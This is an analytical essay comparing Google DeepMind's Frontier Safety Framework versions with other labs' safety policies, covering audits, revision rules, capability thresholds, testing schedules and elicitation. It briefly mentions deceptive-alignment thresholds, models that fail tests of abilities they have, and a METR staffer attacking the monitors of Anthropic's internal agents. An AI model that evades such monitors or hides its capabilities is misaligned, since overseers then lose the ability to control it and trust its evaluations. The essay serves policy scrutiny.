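Google DeepMind promises neither kind of check. Under version 2.0 of its framework, it "may" use additional external evaluators if it needs their expertise to tell how close a model is to a CCL. They could improve the tests, but they wouldn't check whether the company had followed its framework. Version 3.0 added an assessment of the company's adherence to the framework, which is useful, but the reviewers are internal and the company doesn't promise to publish the result.

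Anthropic also let its staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously. It promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, and to release information periodically about reported breaches. Microsoft also offers anonymous reporting, along with protection from retaliation. Google DeepMind's framework has no comparable provisions.

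METR gives a possible defence in a footnote, where it says that companies may have separate policies that cover parts of accountability, "such as internal governance or noncompliance prevention". Google DeepMind presents the framework as a complement to Google's existing safety practices, so the framework alone doesn't show that employees have no way to report a concern. A company can easily address this in its framework, as Microsoft does by referring to its existing reporting channels. The defence is weaker for external audits, because an audit of compliance with the framework would naturally belong in the framework, and outsiders can't rely on one that the company hasn't announced.

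Outside review has gone further in practice than Google DeepMind's framework requires. The company worked with METR on pilot risk assessments. At Anthropic, METR reviewed the automated research section of the company's February 2026 Risk Report, and a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Anthropic has said it will seek external review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions. It has therefore kept a commitment to outside scrutiny while loosening its commitment to pause. Google DeepMind's cooperation is voluntary, and the company can end it without changing its framework.

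### Changing the rules

Companies can revise any commitment in these policies, so how firmly the commitments bind them depends partly on the rules for revision. Google DeepMind promised in version 2.0 to review the framework "periodically" and to publish substantive revisions "as appropriate", but it set no timetable and named nobody who had to approve a change.

METR quotes several firmer rules:

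- Microsoft holds an explicit discussion every six months about how to improve its framework, and its Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews any update before the company adopts it.
- Amazon revisits its framework at least once a year.
- G42 has an annual external review, and its executive leadership committee must approve changes.
- Anthropic requires approval from its board, in consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the board. It publishes the new version before any change takes effect and records the differences in a change log.

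Anthropic's procedure is the most demanding, yet the company later weakened its pause pledge. Board approval makes a change more deliberate, and a change log makes it easier to spot, but neither prevents a company from lowering its standards. Preventing that would require someone outside the company with the power to reject the change.

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind caught up with Amazon on timing by promising to update the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it had reason to believe that the framework, or its own adherence to it, had become materially inadequate. Its governance bodies would review the updated version. Version 3.1 promises an annual review instead of an annual update. This commitment is slightly weaker but more sensible, since a company shouldn't have to rewrite a policy that is working.

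Google DeepMind has also improved how it records changes to the framework. Version 3.0 lists only the dates of earlier versions, so readers have to compare the texts to find that the sentence about a hold was removed. Version 3.1 has a short list of changes, including the higher security level and the new section on governance. The list omits the switch from annual updates to annual reviews.

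## How specific the thresholds and testing rules are

Google DeepMind's commitments on security, release and oversight take effect only when the company finds that a model has reached a CCL or is close to one. If a CCL is vague, or the company tests too rarely or not thoroughly enough, these commitments might never apply to a dangerous model, even if everyone follows the rules.

### Which capabilities count

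In version 1.0, Google DeepMind set seven CCLs in four domains:

- Autonomy: a model that could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware.
- Biosecurity: one level for helping non-experts develop known threats, and another for helping people with at least PhD-level expertise develop new ones.
- Cybersecurity: one level for automating attacks on weakly defended organisations, and another for enabling amateurs to carry out severe attacks.
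- Machine learning research: one level for speeding research up, and another for automating it.

Version 2.0 also has seven CCLs, two of them for deceptive alignment. Google DeepMind explains in a footnote that it removed autonomy because the section on deceptive alignment covers most of the advanced risk, and because its analysis suggested that misuse of an autonomous model would call for SL2 security and no extra deployment safeguards.

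It gives no reason for dropping the level on expert biologists. The new CBRN level covers only "a low-resourced actor", although version 1.0 had warned that new or enhanced agents could make a very severe attack more likely. In the extracts that METR quotes, OpenAI, Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft all have a threshold for help with novel biological weapons. Google DeepMind's coverage was therefore narrower than theirs on one of the worst cases. Version 3.0 restores some of the coverage by extending the level to "low to medium resourced actors".

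### Where the numbers are, and where they went

The wording of four CCLs changed as follows.

| Capability | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or CBRN weapons | Significantly enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats | Significantly assists a low-resourced actor, who becomes substantially more able to cause mass casualties | Adds expected harm "at severe scale" by helping low- to medium-resourced actors |
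| Help with major cyberattacks | Enables an amateur to carry out severe attacks | Cuts costs at least tenfold compared with 2024 AI tools | Adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Faster AI research | Could significantly speed up research, e.g. 3x faster algorithmic progress | Can speed up AI progress substantially, or has done so, e.g. to 2x the 2020–2024 rate | Has substantially sped up AI progress "from historical rates" |
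| Automated AI research | Automates all of it at a fraction of human labour costs | Automates all of it at a competitive cost | Automates the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost |

Only two of the five misuse CCLs in version 2.0 include a number. The tenfold figure for cyberattacks is more useful than the 2x figure for research because it's a minimum with a fixed comparison, while the 2x figure is only an example of "substantially". An outsider could at least design an experiment around the tenfold figure, giving one team the new model and another team 2024 tools, then comparing what each spent.

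The 3x threshold in version 1.0 refers to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same computing power, while the 2x threshold in version 2.0 refers to AI progress as a whole, which also depends on how much computing power developers use. The lower number is therefore not necessarily stricter. If better algorithms account for half of all progress, tripling their pace and leaving the rest unchanged would double the total, and the two thresholds would be equal. Version 2.0 improves more clearly on version 1.0 by naming the years to compare with.

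Google DeepMind's CBRN level has no numerical threshold, and version 2.0 doesn't define a "low-resourced" actor or say how much help is significant. Anthropic's equivalent doesn't quantify help either, but it is much easier to test. In the policy METR quoted in March 2025, Anthropic asks whether a model can significantly help people with basic scientific or technical backgrounds obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. It compares full access to the model with the online resources available in 2023, and assumes the attackers have funding and up to a year. Google DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI, but mentions this only in a footnote, which METR left out.

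Google DeepMind says it chose its CCLs to be conservative, and that it's unclear how much real harm would result if a model reached them. A low threshold can be useful even if it's imprecise, but outsiders can't tell how low these are.

### How other developers measure the pace of research

Anthropic measures progress in effective compute, which combines training compute with gains in algorithmic efficiency. For example, a method that trains an equally good model with half the computing power doubles effective compute on the same hardware. Anthropic estimates that effective compute grew by about 35x a year on average between 2018 and early 2024. A model reaches its higher research threshold if it causes two years of such growth in one year. That is 35 times 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounds to about 1,000x.

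Anthropic's 1,000x and Google DeepMind's 2x both describe a doubling of the pace. Anthropic's number is much larger because it measures total growth over a year, and growth compounds, so doubling the pace squares the yearly multiple. Anthropic specifies what it's counting, but Google DeepMind doesn't define "AI progress" or explain how it would measure the rate.

OpenAI's beta policy also used a figure of 2x, but for a single discovery. A model was "critical" if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a twofold improvement in compute efficiency. OpenAI could test for a discovery like this before research across the industry had sped up.

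Magic and xAI relied on benchmarks, which are standard tests with a score. METR remarks that both companies' policies emphasise quantitative benchmarks "unlike most others", so Google DeepMind's is among the majority that don't. Magic's cut-off is 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. If a model exceeds it, Magic must add a full system of dangerous capability tests to its policy before going much further, though the model isn't necessarily dangerous. xAI's draft gives example cut-offs for Grok with its safeguards in place, such as 15% on a virology test where expert virologists average 22.1%.

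Exact cut-offs can still be poor measures of danger. xAI's draft gives 65% as an example cut-off on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biological knowledge, and notes that GPT-4 scored 82.2%. Yet METR wrote in August 2024 that language models were not substantially more helpful with biological weapons than a search engine. A high score on that test evidently doesn't show that a model can help someone build a weapon. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds on similar grounds, arguing that they offer "important flexibility" while understanding of these risks is still developing.

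This is a good argument against relying on benchmark scores alone, but it doesn't justify leaving a threshold's terms undefined. Anthropic's CBRN threshold is qualitative and still describes the attacker, the time available and the comparison.

### Thresholds in versions 3.0 and 3.1

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind removed both numbers. Its cyber and CBRN levels now depend on "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a baseline without generative AI. One reason to prefer this is that a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack might do little harm if defences had also improved. But expected harm depends on estimates that only the company can make. The CBRN level also depends on "reference scenarios" that version 3.0 doesn't describe.

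The research automation level became more concrete, because Google can compare a model's work and costs with those of its own teams. The acceleration level now applies later, because Google DeepMind replaced "can or has been used" with "has been used". A model that could double the pace of research no longer reaches the CCL until someone has used it to speed research up. Google DeepMind may draw on records of its own progress to judge how close it is, and these are probably better evidence than a benchmark. But the records show a speed-up only after it has happened, and a CCL is supposed to prompt safeguards before the harm.

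Version 3.1 kept this wording and added Tracked Capability Levels for risks below a CCL, including one for CBRN weapons. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new category but notes that the two CBRN levels differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", with no explanation of how to tell these apart in practice. The commentary also calls the level for stealth and situational awareness "notably vague", since it's unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

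The Future of Life Institute's index and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which do score frameworks, also criticise missing numbers and vague commitments. Google DeepMind added to that problem when it removed the numbers from its framework in version 3.0.

### How often Google DeepMind tests

A threshold only works if the company tests its models before they cross it. In version 1.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind was "aiming" to test its models every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model after its main training run). It estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large.

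The company used the same intervals to set the pass mark for its early warning evaluations. It wanted to be confident that a model would pass them before coming within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a CCL. A model that hadn't yet passed should therefore still be below the CCL at the next round of evaluations.

In Version 2.0, Google DeepMind dropped the testing intervals. It instead intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", test any model that might show an exceptional jump in capability, and assess risks before and during training "where appropriate". It kept the alert threshold, but outsiders can't work out the size of the safety margin without a stated interval.

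METR's extracts show how this compares with other policies.

| Policy | Growth that triggers testing | Time that triggers testing | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | 6x effective compute | 3 months of fine-tuning | "aiming to" |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | No figure | "regularly" | "intend to" |
| Anthropic, quoted August 2024 | 4x effective compute | 3 months | "will" |
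| Anthropic, quoted March 2025 | 4x effective compute | 6 months of fine-tuning and similar improvements | "will" |
| OpenAI, beta version | More than 2x effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | "continually" | "will" |
| Naver | 6x performance | 3 months | "our goal" |
| Microsoft | No figure | 6 months | "will" |

At the 35x yearly growth Anthropic estimated, effective compute would double in about ten weeks, quadruple in under five months and grow sixfold in about six months. Google DeepMind's sixfold trigger was the loosest of the three compute triggers, but its three-month rule would usually have required a test sooner.

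METR's descriptions make Google DeepMind's testing rules sound firmer than they were. In August 2024, METR wrote that all three frameworks "require" testing after significant growth in effective compute and at regular intervals, although Google DeepMind had only said it aimed to do this. In March 2025, METR defined the element as "concrete timelines" and listed Google DeepMind under it, based on an extract that gave no interval or fixed time for testing. This is one of the least convincing entries in the presence table. Even xAI's draft was more specific, because it scheduled the tests before public deployment.

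### Should the schedule be fixed?

Google DeepMind has good reasons to avoid a rigid timetable. Effective compute is a poor measure of improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools or fine-tuning. Anthropic tracks those by calendar time because, it says, it has no metric for their effect. But a fixed interval can make a company repeat expensive tests on a model that has barely changed, or let it wait too long after a sudden jump in capability. Anthropic has lengthened its own testing interval from three months to six.

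A company can set a minimum testing frequency and still test more often. Under Anthropic's rule, the Responsible Scaling Officer can order a full assessment at any time, and Microsoft reviews its models at least every six months as well as before deployment. Google DeepMind likewise reserves the right to test more often if progress speeds up, but version 2.0 sets no minimum. A minimum matters most when a company is rushing to release a model, because staff who want more time for testing can point to a rule. Without one, nobody outside the company can show that a test is overdue.

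Version 3.0 partly fixed this by tying testing to release. Google DeepMind assesses risk for the first external deployment of each new frontier model, and again for later versions with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". METR therefore had better grounds for listing the company under evaluation frequency in December 2025 than it had in March.

Version 3.1 describes the process in more detail but narrows the conditions for a full assessment. After each post-training run, Google DeepMind checks whether the model's capabilities have changed materially, and it may run lighter versions of its early warning evaluations. A later version of the model gets a full assessment only if it has improved materially and the company also believes the improvement could undermine its case for accepting the risk. The second condition avoids pointless testing, but it requires the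 company to judge how risky a model is before running the tests meant to measure that risk.

Tying full assessments to external release leaves another gap, because a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. METR notes that merely possessing a dangerous model is risky if it could be stolen. Version 1.0's compute trigger applied whether or not Google DeepMind planned a release. Version 3.1 says that the company manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", which is weaker than requiring a test before internal use.

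Under version 3.1, if a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges it still distant from the CCL and its risks acceptable, the response plan may include "updating the alert threshold". Version 2.0 suggested additional testing in the same situation. Some tests will trigger too early, and recalibrating them is sensible, but additional testing is safer when the company might be wrong about how far the model is from the CCL.

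### Getting the model to show what it can do

A model can fail a test of an ability it has. It may refuse to answer, or it may lack tools that an attacker would give it. Developers therefore try to draw out the model's full ability, a process they call elicitation. They may fine-tune the model, write better prompts or add scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools and work through a task in steps.

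In August 2024, METR quoted Google DeepMind on elicitation only from its list of future work, where the company said it was "working to equip" its evaluators with the latest techniques. Version 1.0 went further than that quotation suggests. In a footnote that METR didn't quote, Google DeepMind defined a model's capabilities to include those that would result from "any reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding. Under this definition, a model could reach a CCL even if its unmodified version failed the test.

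Version 2.0 lacks that definition. Google DeepMind wrote that it would "seek to equip the model with appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations", so that its tests were more likely to reflect the systems people would probably build with the model. The company decides which additions are appropriate, and the sentence doesn't mention removing refusals.

In the policy METR quoted in March 2025, Anthropic assumes that jailbreaks and theft of the weights are possible, so it tests models without the safety training that could hide their abilities. It promises at least basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. OpenAI promised to test versions that had no mitigations and were fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Microsoft scales up its results to allow for the resources that real attackers would have.

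These commitments are stronger than Google DeepMind's because they start from what an attacker could do. Someone who stole the weights could retrain the model for a purpose no legitimate customer would have. A test based on the systems people will probably build, which are mostly ordinary products, might miss what the retrained model can do.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind now seeks to test models with scaffolding and inference computing power suited to the specific scenarios it has identified for each level. It also acknowledges, as it did in version 3.0, that others may put much more effort into drawing out a capability than it puts into testing for it, and concludes that its tests must be conservative. It still sets no minimum like Anthropic's, so readers can't tell how conservative the tests are.
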